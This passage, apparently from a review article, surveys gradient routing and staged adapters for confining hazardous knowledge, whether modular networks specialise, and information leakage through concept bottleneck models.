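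The results also depended on how gradients were accumulated. Large runs add up gradients from several small batches before each update, and GRAM's batches may need to update different modules. At first, every batch in a group had to update the same modules. Letting batches update different modules, while keeping their gradients separate, raised the ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 in a model with 200 million weights, with almost no change on the removed domains.

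### Routing against staging

The LoRA method in these experiments is staged modular training. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general data only, froze it, and then trained one adapter per domain on a mixture of that domain and general text. With complete labels, this method gives a stronger guarantee than GRAM because the base never learns from specialist data. Deleting an adapter restores the base exactly, so the remaining model is a filtered model by construction. GRAM's general weights do learn from specialist data, so researchers have to measure how much they retain.

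LoRA and GRAM did about equally well when the labels were complete. Both closely matched filtering at 800 million weights and across the seven model sizes. On the children's stories, LoRA removed topics more thoroughly than GRAM but did worse on general topics. The specialist data were scarce and the models trained on them only briefly. Both conditions favour small adapters, so LoRA might fall behind with more data and longer training.

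GRAM, filtering and LoRA gave different results when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues randomly removed the labels from half of the data and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, while GRAM ran and trained all its modules on it. GRAM's modules were smaller than before because the original sizes hadn't worked well. With all the specialist components deleted, the compute ratio on the specialist domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering with partial labels.

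Freezing worked as intended in the LoRA models, but the base had already learned virology from unlabelled papers. Similarly, in the arithmetic example, $c$ reaches 1 in the first stage, so no error remains for the adapter to correct, and deleting the adapter removes nothing. GRAM's virology module, by contrast, is present while the network trains on the unlabelled papers, so the module can learn some of their content. This comparison is strong evidence against staging as a way to confine knowledge when training on real data, which is rarely completely labelled.

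The order of the stages may matter as much as staging itself. Ward and colleagues tested a staged baseline in the reverse order. They trained one adapter on labelled examples of an unwanted behaviour, froze it but left it active, and then trained a second adapter on everything else. A frozen component can reduce what another component learns if it is active and already makes the prediction. Routing both adapters at once still did better, though each method was run only once.

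LoRA also did worse when components were combined. With all four GRAM modules on, performance on virology was as good as with the virology module alone, but with all four LoRA adapters on, performance fell in every category. Both methods trained their specialist components one at a time, which is the kind of disconnected training that Schug and colleagues' theorem excludes, so disconnected training can't be the whole reason for the difference. Roland and colleagues don't yet have a clear explanation.

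The shape of the components doesn't seem to cause the general difference between the methods. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the staged adapters as small feedforward modules, each method kept roughly the same strengths and weaknesses. That test used models with 100 million weights, complete labels and one component at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen with missing labels or combined adapters.

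### Costs, label errors and finished models

The overhead in later results is much lower than expected by some readers of the 2024 work, who thought the method would be too inefficient to matter. One doubted that anything like gradient routing could ever bring the overhead of a safer model below a factor of ten. Another noted that researchers had tried modular training for years without it catching on, because a network that shares all its weights tends to perform better. In the later work, SGTM's loss on general knowledge was 5%, and GRAM used the same amount of training compute as the baseline and performed similarly on general text.

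The objection about sharing still applies where subjects overlap. SGTM lost 38% on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate capabilities that depend on the same knowledge. They also expect some developers to avoid GRAM because it complicates training. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't applied it to its production models.

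Absorption is probably easiest when the gaps in the labels are random. If a classifier misses half of all virology papers at random, the missed half closely resembles the labelled half, and the module's features will help to predict it. If the classifier instead misses everything in one style or language, those texts could have less in common with the labelled ones, leaving more for the general weights to learn. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. Ward and colleagues tested detectors with systematic blind spots and found that routing often suppressed the forms of behaviour that the detector missed. They warn that routing can fail if what the module learns from the detected cases doesn't extend to the others.

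Roland and colleagues also haven't tested whether the separation between modules weakens when a model is later trained to follow instructions, which is how developers normally turn a language model into an assistant. They mostly measured how well a model predicts text, which usually goes along with ability on tasks but isn't the same thing.

Existing models are harder still, because their knowledge is already spread through the weights. The original team tried to turn their procedure for removing knowledge into a fine-tuning method and couldn't get it to work. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, had more success with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few experts for each token. They copied the experts that the router picked much more often for hazardous text than for general text, and weakened the originals. They then trained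 the copies on hazardous text, the original experts on general text, and the router to keep the two apart. After they deleted the copies and cleaned up the rest with RMU, one model scored 32.4% on a test of hazardous biology, down from 83.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to only 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with the best rival method. Still, masks alone weren't enough, and the need for a clean-up shows that some of the hazardous knowledge had stayed in the rest of the model.

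Two of gradient routing's inventors have built a research agenda around selective modularity, their term for imposing structure on a network only where it matters for safety and leaving the rest to ordinary training. One ambitious aim is a capable AI research assistant with knowledge of physics but little knowledge of people, computer security or its own situation. They concede that there may be no kind of structure that is both useful enough and practical to impose.

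Another question in the agenda is whether routing changes how a network works or only selects one of its many equivalent forms, such as a rotation that lines up a concept with a chosen neuron. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) offers some evidence that routing changes how the network works. It reports that SGTM makes the target domain more disentangled from everything else, and it controls the degree of disentanglement by varying the share of training steps that use masking.

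Nearly all the results so far concern knowledge, apart from a small gridworld experiment with two goals and the work of Ward and colleagues on unwanted behaviour. Labelling a text as virology is fairly easy, but to route an objective, developers would need to know which examples teach it, and the same action can serve several objectives. The agenda distinguishes capabilities from dispositions, a system's tendencies to behave in certain ways, but expresses uncertainty about how to define either one precisely enough to build a method on it.

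## Whether modules specialise when nothing tells them to

Gradient routing and staged training both require developers to decide which data should train which component. Developers wouldn't need to decide this if modular networks divided their work sensibly by themselves, but most experiments suggest that they usually don't, even on toy problems with an obvious division. Two recent studies are more encouraging about modularity, though neither shows that training will put a function in the module developers intended.

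### Rules, modules and collapse

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, ran one of the most direct tests. Each training example contains two random numbers and a label $c$ that selects one of $R$ rules. In the simplest version, every rule is a weighted sum:

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

One rule might add the numbers, and another might double the first and subtract the second. The modular networks had exactly as many modules as there were rules, so the ideal division was one rule per module. Their output is a weighted sum of the modules' answers, $\hat y = \sum_m p_m \hat y_m$, with weights $p_m$ that add up to 1. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs of roughly equal size:

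- **Monolithic:** one large network receives the numbers and the label.
- **Modular:** every module receives the numbers and the label, and produces both an answer and a score that determines its weight.
- **Modular-op:** the weights depend only on the label, so the numbers can't distract the network when it chooses a module.
- **GT-Modular** (for "ground truth"): the module that matches the label gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.

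Given enough capacity, each design can compute everything the designs below it can. For example, a Modular network could behave exactly like GT-Modular by learning to set its weights from the label.

The researchers trained about 20,000 models, including versions with recurrent and attention modules, on 2 to 32 rules. They drew new examples at every step, so a shortage of data can't explain the results.

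They measured two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go largely unused, and one measure of it is

$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m),$$

where $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average weight. Specialisation is a one-to-one match between modules and rules. One measure of how far a network falls short of it is $1 - I(m;r)/\log R$, where the mutual information $I(m;r)$ is how much the rule tells you about which module is active. Both measures run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

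Suppose a network has four rules and four modules. Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two, and the fourth does nothing. The collapse score is 1 because a module is idle, but the specialisation score is a fairly good 0.25. If all four modules instead contribute equally to every rule, the collapse score is a perfect 0 but the specialisation score is 1. A network can therefore use all its modules without any of them specialising.

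GT-Modular performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. The Modular networks generally beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. Both designs that had to learn their weights specialised better than random weights would, but still poorly, and they also showed collapse. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. Modular-op did only slightly better than Modular, so specifying which information should determine the division wasn't enough to produce it.

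This failure differs from the ambiguity in $y = b(ax)$, where every division has the same loss. Here the specialised networks usually had lower error, so training was missing a better solution that the network could represent. The formula for the output suggests why. The gradient that reaches a module's answer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y_m} = p_m \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y}.$$

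A module with a low weight learns slowly, so its answers stay poor and training does little to raise its weight. A module that learns faster early on can also learn a second rule, because it receives the label and can compute both. Training also has to reach one of many equally good assignments of rules to modules (24 for four modules, about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ for 32). This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it separately.

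Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need additional biases to specialise, but they didn't tune their training settings and tried only soft weights that blend the modules' answers. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) adds such a bias through loss terms that make modules compete for use. Its modules specialised in different classes of images, although only a few layers of the network were modular. Training still determined which module got which classes.

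### What a module must not see

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies linear networks, which are simple enough that exact equations can describe their learning. In its smallest example, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour. The network receives these three features, each coded as $1$ or $-1$, and a label unique to each object. Some of its outputs depend only on the features, while others are unique to each object. The network could produce the feature-based outputs from either the features or memorised labels, but only the features would work for new objects.

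They define systematic generalisation as finding and learning a part of the task with lower rank than the whole. Rank is the number of independent directions in the data. The full task has rank 8, so the network has to see all eight objects to learn it. The part that links features to feature-based outputs has rank 3. Three randomly chosen objects determine that part 57% of the time, and four do so 91% of the time. Four objects fail only if they form two pairs of exact opposites, as 6 of the 70 possible sets do. A module that learned only this part would probably need just four of the eight objects.

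A network with one hidden layer computes $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. Starting from small random weights, it learns a set of modes, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. The strength of a mode after $t$ rounds of training is

$$\pi(t) = \frac{\lambda/\delta}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\delta \pi_0}\right)e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the mode's inputs and outputs vary together, $\delta$ how much its inputs vary, $\pi_0$ its initial strength, and $\tau$ the time scale of learning. The mode's strength follows an S-shaped curve from near zero to $\lambda/\delta$, and modes with larger $\lambda$ rise sooner. Features and labels occur together in the data, so the mode that produces the feature-based outputs draws on both, and a network can't strengthen its use of the features without also strengthening its use of the labels. Jarvis and colleagues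 prove that a fully connected network never learns a systematic mapping for any dataset in their family.

This is a strict verdict, since any use of the labels counts as failure. If the input contains $k$ copies of the label, each of size $r$, and training covers all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ features, the model's algebra gives the labels' share of each feature-based output as

$$\frac{k r^2}{2^n + k r^2}.$$

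For three features and three copies of size 1, the share is 3/11, or 27%. For ten features, it is 0.3%. A network could therefore fail to meet the definition and still generalise well if it trained on enough of the combinations.

Giving each kind of output its own hidden layer helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the module for the feature-based outputs still receives the labels. That module becomes systematic only if the designers also separate the inputs. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the only consistent correlation in a module's data must be the one it is supposed to learn. If many of the red things in the training pictures are Ferraris, a module meant to detect red may learn to detect the logo instead.

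They also tested image networks on pictures of three handwritten digits. The networks had to name each digit and assign the whole number to one of 1,000 unrelated categories. When one network did both jobs, learning the categories interfered with recognising digits in new pictures. When two half-sized networks each did one job, the digit network generalised almost perfectly, even though both received the same pictures. Separating the outputs was enough here, perhaps because the pictures contained no ready-made label for the whole number.

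### How thin the link must be

Even modules with separate inputs may not specialise if they can communicate. Béna and Goodman (*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, 2025) connected two recurrent modules of 25 neurons and gave each a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module only a single bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

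The researchers varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. A standard measure of structural modularity then equals

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for none. They describe networks with $Q$ above 0.4 as very modular. At that level, the modules have at most 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, yet they showed only weak specialisation. It rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. (A single connection each way gives a $Q$ of about 0.498.) Three measures agreed on this pattern, including how well a new network could read each digit from one module's activity and how much damage it did to remove a module.

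Specialisation also depended on the data and on spare capacity. The modules didn't specialise when the two digits were strongly correlated. They specialised much less when each module received both digits, and then mainly when each was too small to recognise both. This is discouraging for large models, whose components usually have spare capacity.

A module that sees only its own digit can get information about the other only through the connections, so a low specialisation score may mean that information has passed between the modules, not that both have learned to recognise both digits. In networks where each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied information. This gets a low specialisation score, but Béna and Goodman point out that it is arguably a division of labour. It might even suit developers who wanted one module to make all the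 decisions, but they wouldn't have chosen which module that was.

### Functions in ordinary networks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules in trained networks that had none built in. They froze the weights and, for a chosen task, trained a mask that kept or deleted each weight, with a penalty for every weight kept. The surviving weights are a candidate module for that task. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and keeps the rest, which shows whether the network can do the task without them.

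Networks that learned both addition and multiplication used partly separate weights for the two, especially in their hidden layers, so ordinary training does separate functions to some extent. More surprisingly, networks that learned to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum, learned addition twice, although one adder could have computed both. After the researchers deleted the weights that a recurrent network used for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 2% but stayed at 100% on the second. In a feedforward network, accuracy fell to 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second.

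Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends more on where a task's inputs and outputs are than on what the task computes. If that generalises, other parts of a network may learn to add even when a developer has included an "addition module".

Training a mask is a search, so it can find weights that could do a task but that the network wasn't using for it. The inverted masks are stronger evidence because they show what the network loses without those weights.

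### Modular layers that do learn their functions

The strongest evidence that structure can shape function comes from *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, a December 2025 study by Qian, Liang and Fiete. They trained fully connected networks to compute four separate functions of four inputs. With ordinary training, the networks mixed the inputs in early layers and separated them again later. Adding noise that grew with each neuron's activity, or an equivalent penalty, led the networks to keep the four computations apart. But the data needed to discover this division grew exponentially with the number of functions.

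In another experiment, the researchers built the division into the network. Each input went to its own module, the modules' outputs fed into three fully connected layers, and training used no special penalty. The modules could have passed their inputs along unchanged and left all the work to the later layers. The later layers did take over part of the work when the modules were too shallow, but this changed abruptly once the modules had two layers. Each module then learned its whole function, however deep the later layers were. The researchers don't yet have a theory that explains this transition, but it is good evidence of a bias towards the intended division, which the final loss doesn't require.

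This doesn't conflict with the negative results, because the wiring had already assigned each function to a module. Every module received one input, had no connections to the others, and could contribute only to functions of that input. Jarvis and colleagues' theory requires similar separation, and Béna and Goodman's experiments show specialisation rising at this extreme. By contrast, Mittal and colleagues' modules all received the same information and had to learn which rules to handle.

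Even this favourable design sometimes failed, because separate wiring fixed each module's input but didn't fully determine what the module computed from it. In a related task, two modules each received one number, and the network had to learn a bell-shaped function of $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ from pairs with the same sign. In 2 or 3 of 20 runs, the modules learned something like $x^2$ with the sign of $x$ attached, and the next stage ignored the sign of the total. This gives the right answer when the signs match, but when they differ, the squares partly cancel and the answer is wrong.

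### Modules that are not neurons

An October 2026 study argues that researchers have missed modularity by looking for it in individual neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activity that can each involve every neuron. They tested for a double dissociation, in which removing subspace A harms task A but not task B, and removing subspace B does the reverse. Their index is

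$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(\Delta'_A, \Delta'_B),\, 0\big),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the drop in accuracy on the targeted task and each $\Delta'$ is the drop on the other. A value of 1 would mean perfect separation.

One study trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 11 simple cognitive tasks and compared two tasks with nothing in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose neurons use the tanh function, removing groups of neurons gave an index of 0.00. Removing subspaces found by rotating the activity gave 0.37, and allowing any well-behaved invertible linear map instead of only rotations gave 0.47.

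The method seems to find separation that is really there, which needed checking because a flexible enough search might find it in anything. In a different set of networks, which judged either motion or colour, learned maps scored 0.26 on average. Maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.01, and random maps with the same amount of distortion scored less than 0.001. When two of the 11 tasks shared much of their computation, the best score was only 0.05.

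The results for vision and language models are weaker evidence about function, because Saha and colleagues tested only whether nearby points in a subspace shared the right property, such as artistic style. They did not remove the subspace and measure the effect on behaviour. This matters because in their motion-and-colour networks, a single direction predicted the motion signal well, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

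A network's subspaces can separate functions that its named modules mix. Suppose two modules output the sum and the difference of two functions, much like the student's modules in the earlier example. Neither module has specialised, but a rotation separates the functions perfectly, so the network is modular in Saha and colleagues' sense. The October study therefore doesn't contradict Mittal and colleagues, but it does show that finding no specialisation in neurons or named modules can't establish that the functions are inseparable.

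*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) raises a similar concern. It compared neighbouring checkpoints during pretraining and found that importance shifted among individual neurons in ways that were less apparent in totals for whole experts. Anyone who tracks only whole experts could miss part of this change.

### What staging adds

Each module in GT-Modular specialises because it has a weight of 0 on every rule but its own, so its gradient comes only from that rule. Staged training can produce the same assignment of data to modules by training module 1 on rule 1, freezing it, and then training module 2 on rule 2. If the modules share no trainable layers, the order makes no difference to what each one learns. Mittal and colleagues' models did share an encoder and a decoder, so staging them would have required deciding when to freeze those. The benefit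 comes from the assignment rather than the order, and routing gradients by data label can supply a similar assignment while everything trains together.

Recent systems use staging this way. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) trains one LoRA adapter on each reasoning dataset, freezes them, and then trains a router to choose between them. The router only has to learn when to use existing experts, whereas joint training would have to learn the experts and the routing together. But the second stage also trains new adapters on the model's attention layers. Freezing the experts doesn't prevent these new adapters from learning some reasoning too, although the stated aim is to learn selection rather than relearn reasoning.

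The assignment is limited by how well the developers know the task. GT-Modular needs the correct rule label for every example, during both training and use. Each stage's data must also exclude correlations the module shouldn't learn, as in the Ferrari example. Modules trained entirely separately may not work together, which is why Schug and colleagues' theorem requires tasks that link them.

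## Whether training in stages stops unintended information from passing between components

Developers have to connect their modules after training them, and even a frozen module can pass on more information than they intended. Concept bottleneck models are a good test of how much this matters, because researchers have trained the same two-part networks both in stages and all at once.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

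A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing. It then predicts a label, such as the species, from those concepts alone. People can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong to get a new prediction of the label.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared three training regimes for a model whose prediction is $h(g(x))$, where $g$ is the concept part and $h$ is the label part. Each training example has an input $x$, true concepts $c$ and a true label $y$.

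- In independent training, $g$ learns to predict $c$ from $x$, while $h$ separately learns to predict $y$ from the true $c$. Developers connect the two parts only afterwards.
- In sequential training, $g$ learns in the same way and is then frozen, and $h$ learns to predict $y$ from the output of $g$.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising $L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of getting the concepts right.

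Sequential training is staged modular training with two components, and joint training is the natural comparison. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, Koh and colleagues got error rates of 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint. An ordinary network without a bottleneck got 17.5%. The joint models also predicted the concepts slightly more accurately than the independent and sequential models, so joint training seemed to have no drawback.

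### Hidden information under joint training

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, suspected that the joint models were bypassing the bottleneck. They used knee x-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis from ten clinical features, and gave each model a bottleneck with only one of the ten. The true value of a single feature predicts the grade fairly poorly, with errors between 0.59 and 0.80 depending on the feature. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten. The one number in the bottleneck must have carried much more information than the feature it was named after.

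Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced a cleaner case by leaving out a concept. Their data came from three independent random numbers, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. The bottleneck had two nodes, trained to report the signs of the first two numbers. If those signs agree, the label is certain. If they disagree, it depends entirely on the third number, which amounts to a coin toss. The best possible AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) is therefore

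$$1 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.875,$$

which is what a network trained on the two true signs achieved. The jointly trained bottleneck model achieved 0.999. Each of its nodes also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent.

Adding a third, unlabelled node for the missing concept didn't stop the leakage. The new node didn't reliably represent the concept, and the labelled nodes still carried information about it.

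In joint training, the label's gradient reaches the concept part and trains it to encode anything that helps predict the label. Margeloiu and colleagues pointed out that sequential and independent training provide no such incentive, and their models trained in these two ways performed about as well as the true concepts. They suggested that independent training might be the only version that works as intended. However, the sequential model had a lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten features and tied on the other, which in hindsight suggests that its predictions carried extra information.

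### Leakage from a frozen component

Mahinpei and colleagues tested sequential training in an extreme case. They used pictures of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and defined two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. They trained the concept part, froze it, and then trained the label part to tell odd from even using only the two predicted probabilities.

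The true concepts are useless for this task, since they never vary, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%.

The freeze worked as intended, because no odd or even label influenced the concept part, and the researchers could have chosen the second task after freezing it. The guarantee from the coin-toss example therefore holds in full, but information useful for the task still passed between the components.

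The explanation is that a predicted probability is more than a yes or no. The concept part computes a score $s$ for each concept and converts it to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

The score depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Suppose one picture gets a probability of 0.002 and another gets 0.0001. Both mean "not 4", but the label part can learn that pictures like the first are usually odd. The conversion from $s$ to $p$ is reversible, so in principle it loses no information. The concept loss does little to remove the difference, because lowering a probability from 0.002 to 0.0001 reduces the loss by only about 0.002.

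In the experiment, the "4" and "5" scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with each picture's position along the direction in which the pictures varied most. That position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. So the information the label part received from the two scores was mostly each picture's rough position along that direction.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with the concepts "3" and "4" and got 67% accuracy from the concept probabilities. When they rounded each probability to yes or no, accuracy fell to 50.5%. They also ran the test with no digits missing. Knowing only whether a digit is a 3 or a 4 should then give 60% accuracy, since a fifth of the digits are certain and the rest are guesses. The rounded concepts gave 59.6% and the probabilities 64.2%. The leak is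 smaller with all the digits included, but it doesn't depend on the original test's unusual set-up.

Information can leak even through concepts that have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and used the side each image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, the label part told odd from even 92% of the time when given the probabilities and 78% when given the true yes-or-no answers. Leakage increased with the number of concepts because each added score gives the image's position in another direction.

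Seemingly minor design details also affect how much unintended information passes between components. In a synthetic task where the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, a sequential model reached 95.9% when it passed on raw scores and 89.5% when it first converted them to numbers between 0 and 1. A developer therefore can't judge a concept's importance by how useful its predicted value is to the model.

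Sequential training prevents task gradients from reaching the concept part, and *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes it as a "zero-leakage protocol" for that reason. But the digit experiment also blocked those gradients, and information leaked anyway.

### Measuring leakage

Some overlap between a concept and the label is legitimate, because concepts are supposed to help predict labels. Researchers therefore count only the excess. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it, and $Y$ the label. Task leakage occurs when

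$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation of one concept reveals too much about another:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

Birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too, so a good crown detector's output will also help predict throat color. Only information about the throat beyond what this correlation provides counts as leakage.

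In the digit experiment, the true concepts never vary, so $I(C_i; Y) = 0$ and any information about the label is leakage. An accuracy of 69% on a balanced yes-or-no question requires at least 0.11 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for perfect accuracy.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned both inequalities into scores and found that the scores predicted how well models respond to corrections. Their example of the danger is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the number labelled "tumour grade" also encodes evidence of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will unknowingly change the model's estimate of the spread too.

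Comparing totals can miss a leak. Suppose wing colour and beak shape are independent, each is equally likely to take either of two values, and together they determine the species. If the node for wing colour reports beak shape instead, it reveals exactly 1 bit about the species, the same as the true wing colour would. The first inequality then detects nothing, even though everything the node carries is leakage. (The node's poor accuracy on wing colour would give it away.)

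A second measure avoids this problem by asking what the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows the true ones:

$$I(Y; \hat C \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat C, C),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage this way, and so do Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their losses. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell as they should. Some were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, so small differences between models probably mean little.

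A low leakage score also doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one of them, an energy-based model, scored almost zero on both kinds of leakage because it predicts the label directly from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Closing the channel

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each node to encode its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information too, in the worst case the whole input. They add a penalty on any variation in the node that the concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the node's value towards 3 when the answer is yes and towards −3 when it is no. This discourages the differences between one "no" and another that the label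 part used in the digit experiment.

A simpler remedy is to round every concept prediction to yes or no. Researchers call the rounded predictions hard concepts and the unrounded ones soft concepts. Rounding removed the leak in the digit experiment, but it also discards information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a data set in which one label occurs exactly when the concept is impossible to determine. Soft concepts gave 99.7% accuracy and hard ones 51.9%, because rounding removed the uncertainty that identified the label. As a compromise, they ran the concept part many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each answer, and averaged the votes. Accuracy was 95.2% on this task and stayed at 50.2% on the digits. But the average is again a graded number, so it could leak information wherever the votes are split.

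Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues say that a hard, independently trained model can't leak, by definition. Makonnen and colleagues say that hard concepts leak too, but less, and cite the random-boundary experiment. Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of leakage. In that experiment, the true answers to the 100 random questions already gave 78% accuracy, so the formal measures would count none of that as leakage. A developer might still be unhappy, because enough yes-or-no answers can describe a picture in detail.

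Hard concepts can also leak in the formal sense, through their errors. Suppose bone spurs occur in half of patients with mild arthritis and half of those with severe arthritis. A detector finds every spur in the mild cases but misses half of those in the severe cases, perhaps because the severe cases have blurrier x-rays. It then reports spurs in 50% of mild patients and 25% of severe ones. If the two groups are the same size, a patient with reported spurs is twice as likely to have mild arthritis as severe, although actually having spurs is unrelated to severity.

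In independent training, the label part learns from the true concepts, where spurs are uninformative, so it learns to ignore them. The detector's output still carries the extra information, but the label part isn't trained on that output. In sequential training, the label part can learn to use the extra information because it trains on the frozen detector's actual output, including its mistakes. Independent training therefore gives stronger protection than sequential training, because it keeps the parts separate until the end.

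The loss of accuracy depends mostly on whether the concepts are complete. In the original bird experiments, independent training was about four percentage points less accurate than joint training. That task was unusually favourable, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, which together identify the species. In a later study, the independently trained model was right 47.6% of the time with only 22 of the 112 attributes. Rounding alone reduces accuracy less. In the main experiments of *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), hard models were 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate than soft ones on three image data sets.

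Another approach is to give the extra information its own route, or side channel, from the input to the label part. This should keep it out of the named concepts, but Ragkousis and Parbhoo point out that the information in the side channel is hard to interpret and isn't necessarily separate from the concepts. They prefer to let the leak happen in known places, so they first build a decision tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. Where the tree can't divide a group of examples any further, they allow extra branches that use the concept part's probabilities. A user can then see which decisions rely on leaked information and how much it helped.

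### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. In practice, lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the label depends on something missing from the list, a model without leakage must be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because its explanations are clean.

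The paper calls leakage benign if two conditions hold. Each concept's representation must split into a part $\bar C_i$ that changes when someone corrects the concept and a residual $R_i$ that doesn't. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the residuals together supply what the concepts lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

The second, localization, is that what concept $i$ contributes to the prediction stays in $\bar C_i$:

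$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where the subscript $-i$ means all the other concepts. A doctor could then correct the tumour grade without disturbing the hidden evidence of spread.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones during training, leaves the residuals unchanged, and penalises errors in the predicted label. This generalises independent training. Under some assumptions, minimising the term is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. For localization there is no such proof, only the paper's hypothesis that networks tend towards simple solutions and that reading a concept from where it is already encoded is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

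With the 22 bird attributes, a model trained with the extra loss term and 500 additional unlabelled nodes achieved 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for the independently trained model. It predicted the concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. For each species, the nodes with its five largest weights included an average of 4.3 of the independent model's top five. Two independent models shared an average of 4.5, and without the loss term the overlap was 2.0. Adding the term to an ordinary network with no concept loss also made the chosen neurons track their assigned concepts reasonably well.

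This is a good argument against eliminating leakage from every model that is meant to explain itself. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing, though the loss term repaired the ones tested. But the argument doesn't help much if a developer wants to know that only the named information determines a decision. The gain of 26 percentage points came from information outside the 22 concepts, and comparing the five largest weights doesn't rule out a large combined effect from the other 500 nodes. Benign leakage guarantees that people know where a concept is and can change it, but they still don't know what else the system is using.

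### Shuffled concepts

In November 2026, Park published a test that measures what information passes through a bottleneck when its concepts are meaningless. The test randomly reassigns each image's concept labels to a different image and retrains the model. The labels keep their usual frequencies and correlations but contain no information about their new images. If a model can predict only from the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance.

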